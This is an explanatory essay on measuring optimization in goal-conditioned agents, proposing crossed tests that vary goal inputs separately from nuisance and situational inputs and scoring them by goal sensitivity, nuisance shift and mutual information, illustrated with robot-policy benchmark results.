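# Separating goal inputs from nuisance inputs when testing an agent's optimization

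## Why agents that take their goal as an input fail a simple convergence test

A goal-conditioned agent has a goal that depends on an input, such as an instruction or a setting, so the same system pursues a different goal when that input changes. Examples are a delivery robot that drives to whichever room someone types in and a language model that works on whatever task its user describes.

One way to find out whether a system optimizes for anything is to disturb it in many ways and see whether it still ends up in the same place. This convergence test works for a ball rolling into a valley but fails for a goal-conditioned agent, because the goal is one of the things a tester can disturb. When the goal changes, the agent correctly ends up somewhere new, and the tester records a failure to converge. A better test varies the goal and the irrelevant details separately.

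The question belongs to agent foundations, the part of AI safety theory that tries to define agents, goals and optimization. The field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Dovetail, a research group looking for one, says in *Defining optimization* that people mostly feel they know optimization when they see it. The simple convergence test comes from one of the better-known attempts at a definition.

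### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and keeps tending towards the same small set when perturbed along the way. The small set is called the target configuration set, or target set, and the large one is the basin of attraction. The definition applies to the whole physical system, including both the part that steers and the part being steered. It depends only on where the system goes and doesn't require a mind or an intention.

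The essay opens with a short program that computes the square root of two by minimizing (x² − 2)², starting from the guess x = 1. On each pass, it calculates the function's slope at the current guess, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies the slope by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the guess. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the guess rises to 1.004. The passes continue until the slope is practically zero, at about 1.41421. Suppose someone interrupts the program with a debugger and overwrites the guess with 3. Most software would crash or return nonsense after such a change. Here the slope at 3 is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the program still reaches 1.41421, though in a different number of passes.

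The code as printed does not reach the target from every floating-point number, although Flint counts them all as possible starting points. From −1 it settles on the negative root, and from 100 each step overshoots further than the last until the numbers overflow. This basin therefore has an edge, as Flint holds that all basins do.

A billiard table is not an optimizing system in this sense. Moving one ball while the others are rolling changes the arrangement in which they come to rest, and they have no tendency to return to the original one. A satellite is not an optimizing system either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A capped bottle keeps its water in a small space, but a molecule that starts outside the bottle never gets in, so there is no large basin of starting states that converge.

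### Robustness against retargetability

Flint measures an optimizing system's robustness by the number of dimensions along which one can perturb it, and the size of the perturbation it absorbs, without changing its tendency to move toward the target set. Retargetability is a separate measure of whether a microscopic change can turn the system into an equally robust one with a different target set. A ball in a valley has almost no retargetability, because no tiny change will make it roll to a different place. A tree has a little, but it would need new DNA in all of its cells at once to grow leaves of a different shape.

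At the far end of the scale is a robot that moves a vase to a spot whose location is stored in a few memory registers. If someone pushes the vase a metre to the left, the robot brings it back. Altering a few bits in the registers is a far smaller physical change, but it makes the robot carry the vase to a different spot and correct any later push away from it. The square-root program would behave the same way if the 2 in its formula were stored in its own variable. The answer would still be 1.414 after someone overwrote the guess, but it would become 1.732 if they changed the 2 to a 3.

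Pushing the vase and rewriting the register are both perturbations. If a tester puts them on one list and counts how many leave the vase's final position unchanged, every register change will count against the robot. With enough register changes on the list, the robot will look like a weak optimizer or no optimizer at all. For example, suppose the floor has a hundred squares, and the vase's starting square and the target square in the register are both drawn at random. The vase will then end up on each square about equally often, as it would if nobody had moved it.

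*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes toy decision-makers simple enough to work out the test's results exactly. The video-game character Pac-Man can end in one of three ways: killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Each decision-maker takes a parameter θ and returns a probability for each ending. For a utility maximizer, θ is a list of utilities, say 10, 5 and 0. Those numbers can be assigned to the endings in six ways, and each ending gets the 10 in two of them, so the maximizer reaches each ending a third of the time across all six settings. A chooser that ignores θ and picks at random also reaches each ending a third of the time. A chooser that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn" picks the same ending whatever θ is, so it converges perfectly. A test that pools the settings therefore scores the stubborn chooser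 far above the maximizer and gives the maximizer the same score as the random chooser.

(Their word "retargetable" has a different sense from Flint's. It concerns whether reshuffling the parameter can move a decision from one set of outcomes to another, and the random chooser qualifies trivially, because it favours the two fruit endings over the single ghost under every setting. Retargetability in that sense is no evidence that a system follows its parameter.)

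Dovetail's *Optimization* lists both robustness and retargetability as measures of an optimizer's strength, but the pooled test penalizes retargetability.

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, set out the conflict formally. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and Krakovna and Kumar treat an agent as a pattern of live cells and its environment as the pattern around it, the context. Their definitions run as follows:

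- A pattern p is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if p reaches P from every context in C.
- A pattern p is retargetable for a set of possible goals if there is some set of contexts C such that, for each goal in the set, a small change to p yields a pattern that is robust for that goal within C.

One of Krakovna and Kumar's examples is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads its input from a tape and writes its output there. Putting a different input on the tape is a small change that produces a different output, so the machine is retargetable but not robust to contexts that change its input. They suspect that it is hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable, but leave open how large the tradeoff is.

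Some of this tradeoff seems to come from how C is defined. In the Turing machine example, C contains only motionless patterns that don't overlap the machine, so no context in C touches the tape. Within that C, the machine is fully robust for every possible output. The conflict appears only when someone widens C to include, for instance, a moving pattern on course to hit the tape. That vulnerability is real, since a goal that is easy to rewrite can also be rewritten by the wrong party. But it depends on who or what can reach the tape, and has little to do with how well the machine computes once the tape is in place.

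Including the register in the definition of the target lets the robot pass the simple test, but the same move lets the billiard table pass too. The robot's new target set contains every configuration in which the vase stands where the register points. On the floor of a hundred squares, only 100 of the 10,000 combinations of register content and vase position match, so the set is small, and the robot reaches it whatever anyone writes in the register. This reasoning is correct, and it suits Flint's habit of analysing whole systems. But the final arrangement of the balls follows from the starting one, so the set of cases in which the balls lie where their starting positions and speeds send them is also tiny, and the table always reaches it. *Defining optimization* lists a closely related problem among its difficult cases, which is that an observer can always declare that whatever happened was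 the target. The robot differs from the table in that its final state depends on the register and on almost nothing else. To show that, a tester has to track which input changed in which run, and a pooled test discards this information.

### One schema, many objects

The same issue came up soon after Flint posted the essay. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tried to base a notion of general intelligence on the definition. In Shah's proposal, a task is an environment and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set, and it performs well if the system reaches the set quickly and despite perturbations. The generality of the object's intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are and how well it performs on them.

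Flint liked the proposal but pointed out that the object needs some information about which task it is facing. The vase robot can put the vase in many places if someone first enters the right latitude and longitude in its memory, so one could call it slightly general. Strictly, though, a robot with different numbers in its memory is a different physical object, so no single object solves all the tasks. Flint suggested considering an "agent schema" instead, a function that takes the goal from the task and returns the object to put into the environment.

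Shah replied that the tasks could come with a specification attached, but saw a use for Flint's version as well. A person might be able to lock puppies in cages and never do it, so an observer who only watched behaviour would miss the ability. Writing the goal directly into the object avoids the problem of motivation. It also shows a practical difference between goal-conditioned agents whose goal sits in a register, which holds whatever someone writes there, and those that read an instruction and may decline it.

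A reviewer beneath the essay considers Flint's clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a perturbation must still tend towards the target. This fits well with the schema, which pairs each goal with its own basin and target set. If the reviewer is right, pushing the vase moves the system within one basin, while rewriting the register moves it into another.

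So convergence has to be judged with the goal held fixed. If g is a goal and T(g) is its target set, the simple test looks for a single small set in which every run ends, whatever g is. The smallest set that could qualify is the union of all the T(g), which grows as the agent becomes more flexible. The corrected test fixes g, varies everything else, checks whether the runs end in T(g), and then repeats this for another g. The scores come from comparing these groups of runs. Testing a second g is necessary because the stubborn Pac-Man chooser converges perfectly under any fixed setting, and only a change of setting reveals that it ignores θ.

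Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a goal-conditioned agent as a policy π that takes the history so far and a goal ψ and returns an action. With ψ fixed, the agent is an ordinary policy, the counterpart of Flint's object. They also measure competence one goal at a time. The agent must achieve every goal up to a given complexity with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could reach, where δ is the failure rate they allow. A stubborn policy cannot meet this standard by doing well on average, because it fails on each achievable goal that its one favoured outcome does not satisfy.

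A target set can include different outcomes. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot's goal is to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If one run ends with a working machine and the next with an informed engineer, the outcomes differ but the goal is the same. Two different end states are therefore evidence of a changed target only if they don't both belong to the same goal's target set.

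### Goal, situational and nuisance inputs

To hold the goal fixed, a tester has to decide which input carries it, and a sceptic can object that this choice is subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical faults in a behavioural definition, and problems of demarcation in accounts that look for goals inside the mechanism. Someone does have to decide that the vase's position is the outcome of interest and that the scuff marks on the floor are not. But once that choice is written down, experiments can test whether the vase's final position depends on the register and not on the paint on the floor. Two laboratories that disagree about what a goal is can still get the same answer, which is all the objectivity the tests need.

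An input is a goal input if changing it should change which outcome the agent brings about. For the vase robot, it is the destination register. "Should" here describes what a goal-following agent would do, and the test checks whether this agent does it. A new outcome alone is weak evidence that it does, because a broken robot would also fail to bring the vase to the old spot. Flint separates perturbations that change the robot's target from those that destroy the robot, which a single flipped bit can do. Runs from many starting positions gather at a new spot after a change of target, but don't gather anywhere after a breakage.

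A nuisance input is one whose changes should alter neither the target nor the actions needed to reach it. Floor colour is an example if the robot's instructions don't mention colour. If repainting the floor changes where the robot puts the vase, the robot has been at least partly following something other than its register.

An obstacle in the robot's path is a third kind of input, a situational input. When a situational input changes, the agent's actions should change but its target should not. If a chair is between the robot and the vase's destination, a competent robot takes a longer route, with different wheel movements and perhaps a different grip, but puts the vase down in the same place as before.

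Without this middle class, a tester would have to classify the chair as either a goal input or a nuisance input, and both give bad results. If the chair counts as a goal input because the robot's behaviour changed, every detour looks like a new goal, and the most adaptable robots seem to have the least stable goals. But a robot often has to act differently to keep the same goal when circumstances change, so new actions are not evidence of a new goal, which is why the tests score outcomes. Similar actions don't show that the goal stayed the same either, since two destinations at the end of the same corridor require the same movements over most of the route. If the chair counts as a nuisance input, the tester expects identical actions with and without it, so a robot passes by driving straight into the chair.

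## The crossed test: what is varied, what is scored and what each result means

In a crossed test, the tester runs an agent under every combination of its goal settings and irrelevant settings, and records where it ends up each time. Suppose a delivery robot accepts one of four rooms as its destination and works in a building where the floor can be white or black. The destination is the candidate goal input, G, and the floor colour is the candidate nuisance input, N. If the tester has classified the two correctly, the outcome, O, will change with G but not with N, and if not, the scores will show the mistake.

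### Running the test

1. Choose the settings. Four rooms and two floor colours make eight combinations.
2. Write down the target set T(g) for each goal g before the first run, so that nobody can decide afterwards what counts as arriving. Keep a separate category for runs that end in none of the target sets, such as a robot that stops in the corridor.
3. Run every combination the same number of times, in random order and from a range of starting positions. Reset the agent between runs, or a robot with a memory may carry on towards the previous room.
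4. Record O for each run, along with the values of G and N.

Statisticians call this a balanced factorial experiment. The lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* use "crossed" for a design in which the experimenter observes all the combinations. Crossing lets the tester distinguish a robot that follows the request from one that reacts to something that happens to accompany it. If every request for the kitchen happens on a white floor and every request for the laboratory on a black one, a robot that drives to the kitchen whenever it sees white will look obedient. A request for the kitchen on a black floor would reveal that it isn't.

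The target sets should not overlap. If one goal is "the kitchen" and another is "any room on the ground floor", a trip to the kitchen satisfies both, and the scores will understate how well the robot follows its instructions.

In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a small crossed test on simulated robot arms. The table held a red, a blue and a green block, and the instruction named either the red or the blue one as the target. In half of the runs, the red and blue blocks were swapped. The researchers tested two policies (trained controllers) on all four combinations of instruction and layout, from each of 20 starting configurations: π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and Motus, which also predicts video of what will happen next. The layout is a situational input rather than a nuisance input, because moving a block changes the reach required,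 but the crossing works the same way.

To separate choosing a block from managing to lift it, Li and colleagues recorded which block the gripper touched first. First touch is a slightly rough stand-in for the outcome, because a gripper can brush one block on its way to another. These are the counts, out of 20 runs per cell:

| Policy and layout | Request: red (touched red / blue / green) | Request: blue (touched red / blue / green) |
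|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 18 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 17 / 0 |
| π0.5, swapped | 19 / 1 / 0 | 5 / 15 / 0 |
| Motus, original | 13 / 1 / 6 | 13 / 1 / 6 |
| Motus, swapped | 12 / 5 / 3 | 10 / 6 / 4 |

### Goal sensitivity

Goal sensitivity is the rate at which the agent reaches a target when that target is its goal, minus the rate at which it reaches the same target when its goal is something else:

S(g) = P(O ∈ T(g) | G = g) − P(O ∈ T(g) | G = g′)

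With more than two goals, the tester averages the second term over all the other goals g′, then averages S(g) over g. An agent that always goes to the requested room scores 1, and one whose destination doesn't depend on the request scores 0. The score is negative if requesting a room makes the agent less likely to go there.

In the original layout, π0.5 first touched the red block in 18 of 20 runs when the instruction specified red and in 3 of 20 when it specified blue. Its sensitivity for red is therefore 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. For blue it is 0.85 − 0 = 0.85, and the average over both colours and both layouts is 0.75. Motus first touched red 13 times under each instruction, so its sensitivity for red in that layout is zero. Its overall average is about 0.04.

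A plain success rate would have made Motus look better at following instructions. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs when the instruction requested red in the original layout, and in 40% of its runs overall, which could be mistaken for mediocre ability. Most of those successes occurred because Motus tended to reach for red and the instruction happened to request it. The subtraction removes them because this tendency contributes equally to both terms.

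Averages can hide how often the agent gets both requests right from the same start, so Li and colleagues also scored pairs of runs, checking whether the agent touched the correct block under both instructions. An agent that always touches the same block fails this test. π0.5 passed in 29 of 40 pairs, and Motus in 1 of 40.

They then extended the idea to ten scenes with varying numbers of candidate objects, replaying each starting state once for every candidate. A chooser that ignores the instruction and picks at random on each run gets every run right a quarter of the time with two candidates, and one time in 27 with three. Across the ten scenes, its expected score was 16%. Ten trained policies together followed every instruction on only 3.9% of starting states.

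The policies more likely scored below chance because they tended to move the same object whatever the instruction than because they acted against their instructions. On 68% of the starting states, they moved the same object under every instruction. Doing so always scores zero on this measure, while choosing at random sometimes succeeds by chance. The instructions were possible to follow, since a GPT-6 agent used as the positive control (a system that should be able to pass) followed every instruction on 88% of its starting states.

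### Nuisance shift

Nuisance shift measures how far the outcomes move when the nuisance input changes and the goal stays fixed. A convenient distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two outcome distributions:

D(g; n, n′) = ½ Σₒ |P(o | g, n) − P(o | g, n′)|

The shift is the smallest share of runs that would have to end differently to turn one distribution into the other. If the robot is told to go to the kitchen and gets there in 97% of runs on a white floor but 91% on a black one, and the 6% difference is made up of runs that end in the laboratory, the shift is 0.06. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

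An instruction can contain both kinds of input, because its meaning sets the goal while its wording should make no difference. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) separates the two by repeating each placement task from the same physical start with three wordings of the instruction. In one task, the robot must put a bottle of mustard to the right of a box of raisins, and two of the wordings differ in which object is the subject of the clause about position. Since the goal and the scene are the same, any systematic difference between wordings in how often the mustard ends up on the right is nuisance shift.

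The same distance can score situational inputs, which shouldn't change the target either. When the red and blue blocks swapped places, the distribution of first touches shifted by 0.10 for π0.5 under each instruction, and by 0.20 and 0.25 for Motus. With 20 runs per cell, chance alone could easily produce a shift of 0.10, and showing that a shift is close to zero takes many more runs.

### The same test in bits

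Testing many goal and nuisance settings produces many pairwise comparisons, which information theory can summarize in a few numbers. The entropy of the outcomes, H(O), measures in bits how uncertain they are. If the outcome is one of four equally likely rooms, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify the room. Mutual information, I(O;G), is how much knowing the goal setting reduces this uncertainty on average.

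The total information that the two inputs carry about the outcome splits into two parts:

I(O; G, N) = I(O; G) + I(O; N | G)

I(O;G) measures how much knowing the goal setting reduces uncertainty about the outcome. I(O;N|G) measures how much further the uncertainty falls when the nuisance setting is also known. It is zero exactly when, for each goal, the outcome distribution is the same under every nuisance setting. The remaining uncertainty, H(O|G,N), comes from chance and from anything the tester varied but did not include in G or N, such as the starting position.

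Suppose the delivery robot is sent to each of its four destinations equally often, and reaches the correct room 97% of the time and each wrong room 1% of the time. Over all destinations combined, it ends up in each room a quarter of the time, so the pooled outcomes have the maximum entropy of 2 bits. A robot that picks rooms uniformly at random would produce the same pooled distribution.

With the goal fixed, the picture is very different. The remaining entropy is

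H(O | G) = −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 bits

The goal input therefore accounts for about 2 − 0.24 = 1.76 of the 2 bits, compared with none for the die-rolling robot. Goal sensitivity separates the two just as clearly, at 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96 compared with 0 for the die-rolling robot.

Floor colour may explain part of the 0.24 bits. Suppose the robot never errs on white floors and arrives correctly 94% of the time on black ones, again with evenly spread errors. Its overall accuracy is still 97% and I(O;G) is still 1.76 bits, but floor colour now accounts for about 0.03 of the remaining 0.24 bits. That small figure understates the problem, because all of the robot's errors happen on black floors. The nuisance shift of 0.06 describes the problem better, which is a good reason to report it alongside the bits.

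Brain–computer interface researchers use the same arithmetic for devices that let a person select a letter or other option through brain activity. The option the person wants corresponds to G, and the device's selection corresponds to O. According to *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, the standard formula assumes independent selections, equally likely options and errors spread evenly across the wrong options. The last assumption matters for robots too. If the delivery robot's errors for each destination all led to one wrong room, a different one for each destination, its accuracy would still be 97%, but the goal input would account for 1.81 bits because predictable errors raise the information score.

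Two variables can have high mutual information without either affecting the other. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) therefore defines a causal version, which measures how much uncertainty about an outcome falls when someone intervenes to set the input according to a chosen protocol. In a crossed test the tester sets G at random, so I(O;G) can already be interpreted causally. A log of ordinary deliveries would not support that interpretation, because people may request the kitchen mostly at noon, when the robot is near the kitchen anyway.

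Based on Li and colleagues' counts, the goal input carries about 0.69 bits of information for π0.5 in the original layout, out of a possible 1 bit for two equally likely requests. For Motus the figure is 0. Small samples inflate such estimates because random differences between cells also count as information. Shuffling the goal labels and recalculating shows how much of the figure chance could produce.

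### Outcomes have to move to the named target

Suppose the delivery robot's room numbers are off by one, so that it goes to the room after the requested one 97% of the time and to each of the other three 1% of the time. The goal input still accounts for 1.76 bits, the same as for the obedient robot, because the request predicts the destination equally well. The two robots differ in goal sensitivity. The off-by-one robot reaches a given room 1% of the time when that room is the goal and 33% of the time on average when another room is, so its score is −0.32.

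The same problem arises in brain–computer interface research. *Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface*, a study with four options, sets the information rate to zero whenever accuracy is 25% or lower, because the formula would otherwise give a positive rate for accuracy below chance. At 0% accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the other three options, the formula gives 0.42 bits, because each wrong choice lets an observer rule out one of the four options.

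A policy can also seem sensitive to its goal when a changed instruction merely confuses it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instructions of robot policies in LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated pick-and-place tasks. When they gave a policy called GR00T N1.7 a random sentence instead of its instruction, its success on the original task fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. That would count as a large effect in a test that checks only whether the instruction affects the result. But when the instruction named a different object in plain view, the policy went for that object in 1.3% of runs and for the old one in 96.5%, so changing the words could disrupt the policy but hardly ever redirect it. Jiang and colleagues therefore count an instruction as followed only if changing it in a fixed scene moves behaviour "toward the newly specified target".

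An agent can also respond to a new request by coherently doing the wrong task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labelled 381 runs of π0.5 after altering the request or the scene. In 52% of them the policy repeated the original task, and in another 15% it carried out some other task from its training instead of the required one. A measure of change would count that 15% as evidence of goal-following, but goal sensitivity does not, because the other trained task is no closer to the request than the original task.

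### Why the two inputs have to be crossed

Suppose a robot obeys on a white floor and does the opposite on a black one. With two rooms, its outcomes are:

| | White floor | Black floor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: kitchen | kitchen | laboratory |
| Goal: laboratory | laboratory | kitchen |

Averaged over the floors, the robot ends up in the kitchen half the time whether its goal is the kitchen or the laboratory, so its goal sensitivity is zero. Averaged over the goals, it ends up in the kitchen half the time on either floor, so the floor seems to have no effect either. But anyone who knows both the goal and the floor can predict the room with certainty.

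I(O;G) and I(O;N) are both 0 bits, while I(O;G,N) is 1 bit, so the information comes from the combination of the goal and the floor. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. The formula above assigns the whole bit to the floor, through I(O;N|G), but splitting the total in the other order, as I(O;N) + I(O;G|N), assigns it to the goal.

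The nuisance shift defined above detects this robot's dependence on floor color because it holds the goal fixed. For each goal, repainting the floor moves every run to the other room, so the shift is 1. To see how floor color affects whether the robot obeys, the tester also has to compute goal sensitivity separately for each floor. It is +1 on white and −1 on black, which average to the overall zero.

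The tester needs to try every combination of goal and floor color, because changing one input at a time can miss how the two interact. Suppose the robot goes to the kitchen when its goal is "kitchen" and the floor is white. It goes to the laboratory if the tester changes only the goal to "laboratory", and also if the tester changes only the floor to black. The tester now knows that the floor matters but may conclude that black floors attract the robot to the laboratory. Only the fourth combination, "laboratory" on a black floor, would show that black floors reverse the robot's choices, because the robot would go to the kitchen.

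This shortcut can also pass an agent that should fail. Suppose a robot follows its instructions on white floors but always goes to the kitchen on black ones. Start again with a white floor and the kitchen as the goal. The robot correctly goes to the laboratory when only the goal changes, and still goes to the kitchen when only the floor changes. It passes both tests even though it ignores its instructions on black floors. Again, the only combination that would reveal the failure, a black floor with the laboratory as the goal, was not tested.

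The statistician George Box told a story about this kind of oversight in *Do Interactions Matter?* (1989). An experimenter who wants to breed rabbits tries an empty hutch, then a doe alone, then a buck alone, and gets no rabbits each time. Putting both in the hutch produces eight.

Interactions are common in robot policies too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a policy called OpenVLA-OFT under six kinds of disturbance, such as changes of lighting and camera angle, first singly and then in pairs. The policy consistently succeeded less often under pairs than the single results would predict if the disturbances acted independently. None of the six changed the goal, so this is evidence about how nuisance and situational inputs interact with each other, but it gives little reason to expect that goals don't interact with them.

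Crossing the two inputs takes fewer runs than changing one at a time, because every run counts towards both comparisons. With two goals, two floors and 20 runs per combination, a tester needs 80 runs and can compare 40 runs with 40 for each input. Changing one input at a time uses three combinations, each of which needs 40 runs to give the same comparisons, for a total of 120.

The number of combinations grows quickly. *Multi-Factor Experiments* gives the example of four inputs with two values each and two inputs with three, which makes 144. A Latin square, a grid in which each setting of one factor appears once in every row and every column, reduces the number. For three goals, three floor colours and three light levels, it needs 9 combinations instead of 27. But the tester can then no longer tell an effect of the light from an interaction between goal and floor colour. A Latin square is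 therefore a poor choice for a test that exists partly to find such interactions, unless a smaller fully crossed test has already shown them to be unlikely.

### Reading the four patterns

The two scores can each be high or low, which gives four patterns:

| | Low nuisance shift | High nuisance shift |
|---|---|---|
| **High goal sensitivity** | The agent follows the goal input, at least over the settings in the test. | The agent follows the goal input, but a supposedly irrelevant input also steers or disrupts it. |
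| **Low goal sensitivity** | The agent has a built-in target, or behaves equally randomly in every condition. | A different input is steering the agent, or obedience in some conditions cancels disobedience in others. |

A tester hopes to see high sensitivity with a low shift in a goal-conditioned agent, but this result depends on how the tester defined the target sets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, gave six robot policies a new request in a familiar scene. Two of them, π0 and π0-FAST, went to where the requested object had stood during training, although it was now somewhere else. They failed if T(g) is "the requested object", but they followed the instruction well if T(g) is "that object's usual place", because the instruction still determined which place they went to.

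When both scores are high, it helps to look at where the runs end after the nuisance input changes. Suppose the delivery robot always reaches the correct room on white floors but only 40% of the time on black ones. If the failed runs scatter over the other rooms, the black floor is probably impairing the robot, perhaps by interfering with its cameras. If they all end in the kitchen, the floor colour is acting as a second goal input that competes with the first.

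Low sensitivity with a high shift often means that the tester has swapped the goal and nuisance labels. A robot that goes to the kitchen on white floors and to the laboratory on black ones, whatever its orders, has a goal sensitivity of 0 and a nuisance shift of 1. With the labels corrected, the same robot is an ideal goal-conditioned agent whose goal input is the floor color. The robot that reverses its orders on black floors also has low sensitivity and a high shift, and the tester can distinguish the two robots only by scoring each floor color separately.

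The results are most misleading when both scores are low. A robot that always goes to the kitchen and a robot that picks rooms by rolling a die both score 0 and 0, since neither the goal nor the floor affects their behavior. Their outcome entropies, 0 bits and 2 bits respectively, distinguish them. But an entropy of 0 doesn't prove that anything is optimizing, because a robot with a flat battery in the kitchen also ends every run there. The tester has to vary the starting position and block the usual route. If the robot still reaches the kitchen, it has a built-in target and may be pursuing it very effectively. The square-root program with a fixed 2 in its formula also has a built-in target, though it isn't an agent.

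Trained robots can behave this way even though they accept instructions. In *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), GR00T N1.7 had to pick up a tool and break blocks of ice. It succeeded in 77% of runs with the original instruction, 70% with a paraphrase and 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today". A remark about the weather isn't a rival goal, so these figures don't measure goal sensitivity directly. But they show that the policy can break the ice without being asked, presumably because each training scene had only one task. Low nuisance shift means little in such cases. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions reduced most policies' success relatively little. But when they requested a different object in the same scene, success dropped to nearly zero, which showed that the apparent robustness came largely from ignoring the instructions.

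An agent can also be sensitive to its goal input and still have a built-in tendency. A policy in *InstructMove* (2026) reached a newly named object at a rate of 0.72, so the instruction redirected it. But it also often grasped something when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there. A test with only valid goals would miss this, so a few runs with no goal are worth adding to show what the agent does by default.

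Neither score measures how strongly an agent optimizes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) come closer with a ratio in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They take the agent's average return on a task, subtract what random actions would get, and divide by the same difference for an agent that fully uses the same abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than random actions.

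The ratio was designed for tasks given to a language model, but a tester can also calculate it for a target nobody requested. Suppose a robot ends up in the kitchen in 97% of runs, whatever its orders, and in each of the three other rooms in 1%. Suppose also that random driving would end in each room a quarter of the time, and that the robot's motors and sensors would let it reach any room in 98% of runs. The robot's score for reaching the kitchen is (0.97 − 0.25)/(0.98 − 0.25), or about 0.99. If the orders name each room equally often, the robot reaches the requested room in a quarter of runs, so its score for following orders is 0.

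## Sorting the inputs and checking that each change reached the agent

The scores of a crossed test mean little if the tester has put an input in the wrong class or if a change never reached the agent. A robot that keeps receiving yesterday's request will have a goal sensitivity of zero however obedient it is. The tester can't detect either mistake from the scores, so has to rule both out separately.

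### Which kind of input is it?

Chen and colleagues sort changes by whether they alter the action that success requires. For a scene s and an instruction ℓ, they write a\*(s, ℓ) for that requirement. It covers which object has to move and where it has to go, but not incidental details such as small variations in the arm's path. If a change turns s and ℓ into s′ and ℓ′, then

Δa = 1 if a\*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a\*(s, ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

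Their other indicator, Δk, concerns the agent's habits. Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations. The LIBERO benchmark supplies 50 for each task, all in almost the same layout, so a policy can fit them by using the instruction as a key that retrieves a familiar movement. For an idealized policy of this kind, k(ℓ) is the training instruction that most resembles ℓ, and

Δk = 1 if k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

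Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, built a benchmark by altering LIBERO's tasks in several ways, and Chen and colleagues applied both indicators to four of these changes:

| Change | Δk | Δa | Chen and colleagues' class | Success condition | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased instruction | 0 | 0 | nuisance | same | nuisance |
| New appearance of an object | 0 | 0 | nuisance | same | nuisance |
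| Swapped positions | 0 | 1 | counterfactual | same | situational |
| New task | 0 or 1 | 1 | counterfactual | new | goal |

Their "counterfactual" class includes both situational inputs and goal inputs. That suits their purpose, since a policy that replays familiar movements should fail on both. But in a test of goals, the two kinds of input should produce opposite results, and a pooled success rate would hide which kind a policy can handle. On one group of tasks, for example, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 1.2% of runs with swapped positions and 51.4% of runs with new tasks.

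To identify goal inputs, a tester also has to check whether changing an input alters the success condition, the rule for which end states count as success. Only a change to a goal input alters it. For any other input, the tester can use Δa to tell whether it is situational or a nuisance.

Some changes are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues give the example of turning a red cup blue, which is a nuisance change if the instruction says "the cup". If the instruction says "the red cup", the change leaves the robot with nothing to pick up or makes another red cup the right one. LIBERO-PRO also changes object sizes, and a much larger cup may need a different grip, which would make its size a situational input.

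Δa also depends on how finely the tester describes the action. When Chen and colleagues moved a target object by 10 cm, the arm had to reach somewhere else, yet they count this among the cases where the familiar behaviour can remain valid, because a policy can correct for the move by sight. This ambiguity matters little for sorting, because moving the object leaves the target unchanged under either description, so the tester still expects the same outcome.

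The tester sorts inputs by the required action and the success condition, which both come from the task. The tester doesn't sort by Δk because it depends on how a particular policy represents instructions, which is rarely known in advance. Δk is useful for predicting how a retrieving policy will fail. Given a new task, such a policy will repeat the old one if Δk is 0 and carry out some other familiar task if Δk is 1.

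The table has no row for a change with Δk = 1 and Δa = 0, because Chen and colleagues include only paraphrases that keep the same key. A paraphrase could resemble the training instruction for a different task, and a retrieving policy would then do that task instead. A tester who sorted inputs by their results might mistake the wording for a goal input, when it is a nuisance input that the policy mishandles.

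Testers therefore have to label the inputs before the first run. They should also list the changes by then, or they may drop the awkward ones. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) describes a robot test in which the researchers generated all 400 combinations of task and configuration before evaluating any policy, then used the same set for every policy.

### What a clean change requires

A clean change alters only one input. According to *hf libero pro*, the page for the benchmark's software, a configuration file has a separate switch for each kind of change, and the standard mode allows only one at a time. But one kind of change can still alter several inputs, because Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of a new task lets the set of objects change along with the instruction and the success condition. If a policy then fails, the cause may be an unfamiliar object rather than the new request.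 Changing the request while keeping the scene identical avoids this problem.

A test can also make extra changes by accident. LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark on which Fei and colleagues tested combinations of disturbances, stores settings such as the camera angle in its file names. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *La-JEPA* that the released evaluator appended these settings to the instruction in 8,493 of the 10,030 test variants. In a test meant to change only the camera angle, for example, the robot received a request for alphabet soup followed by the string "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Most tests of camera angle or lighting therefore also tested how the robot handled garbled instructions.

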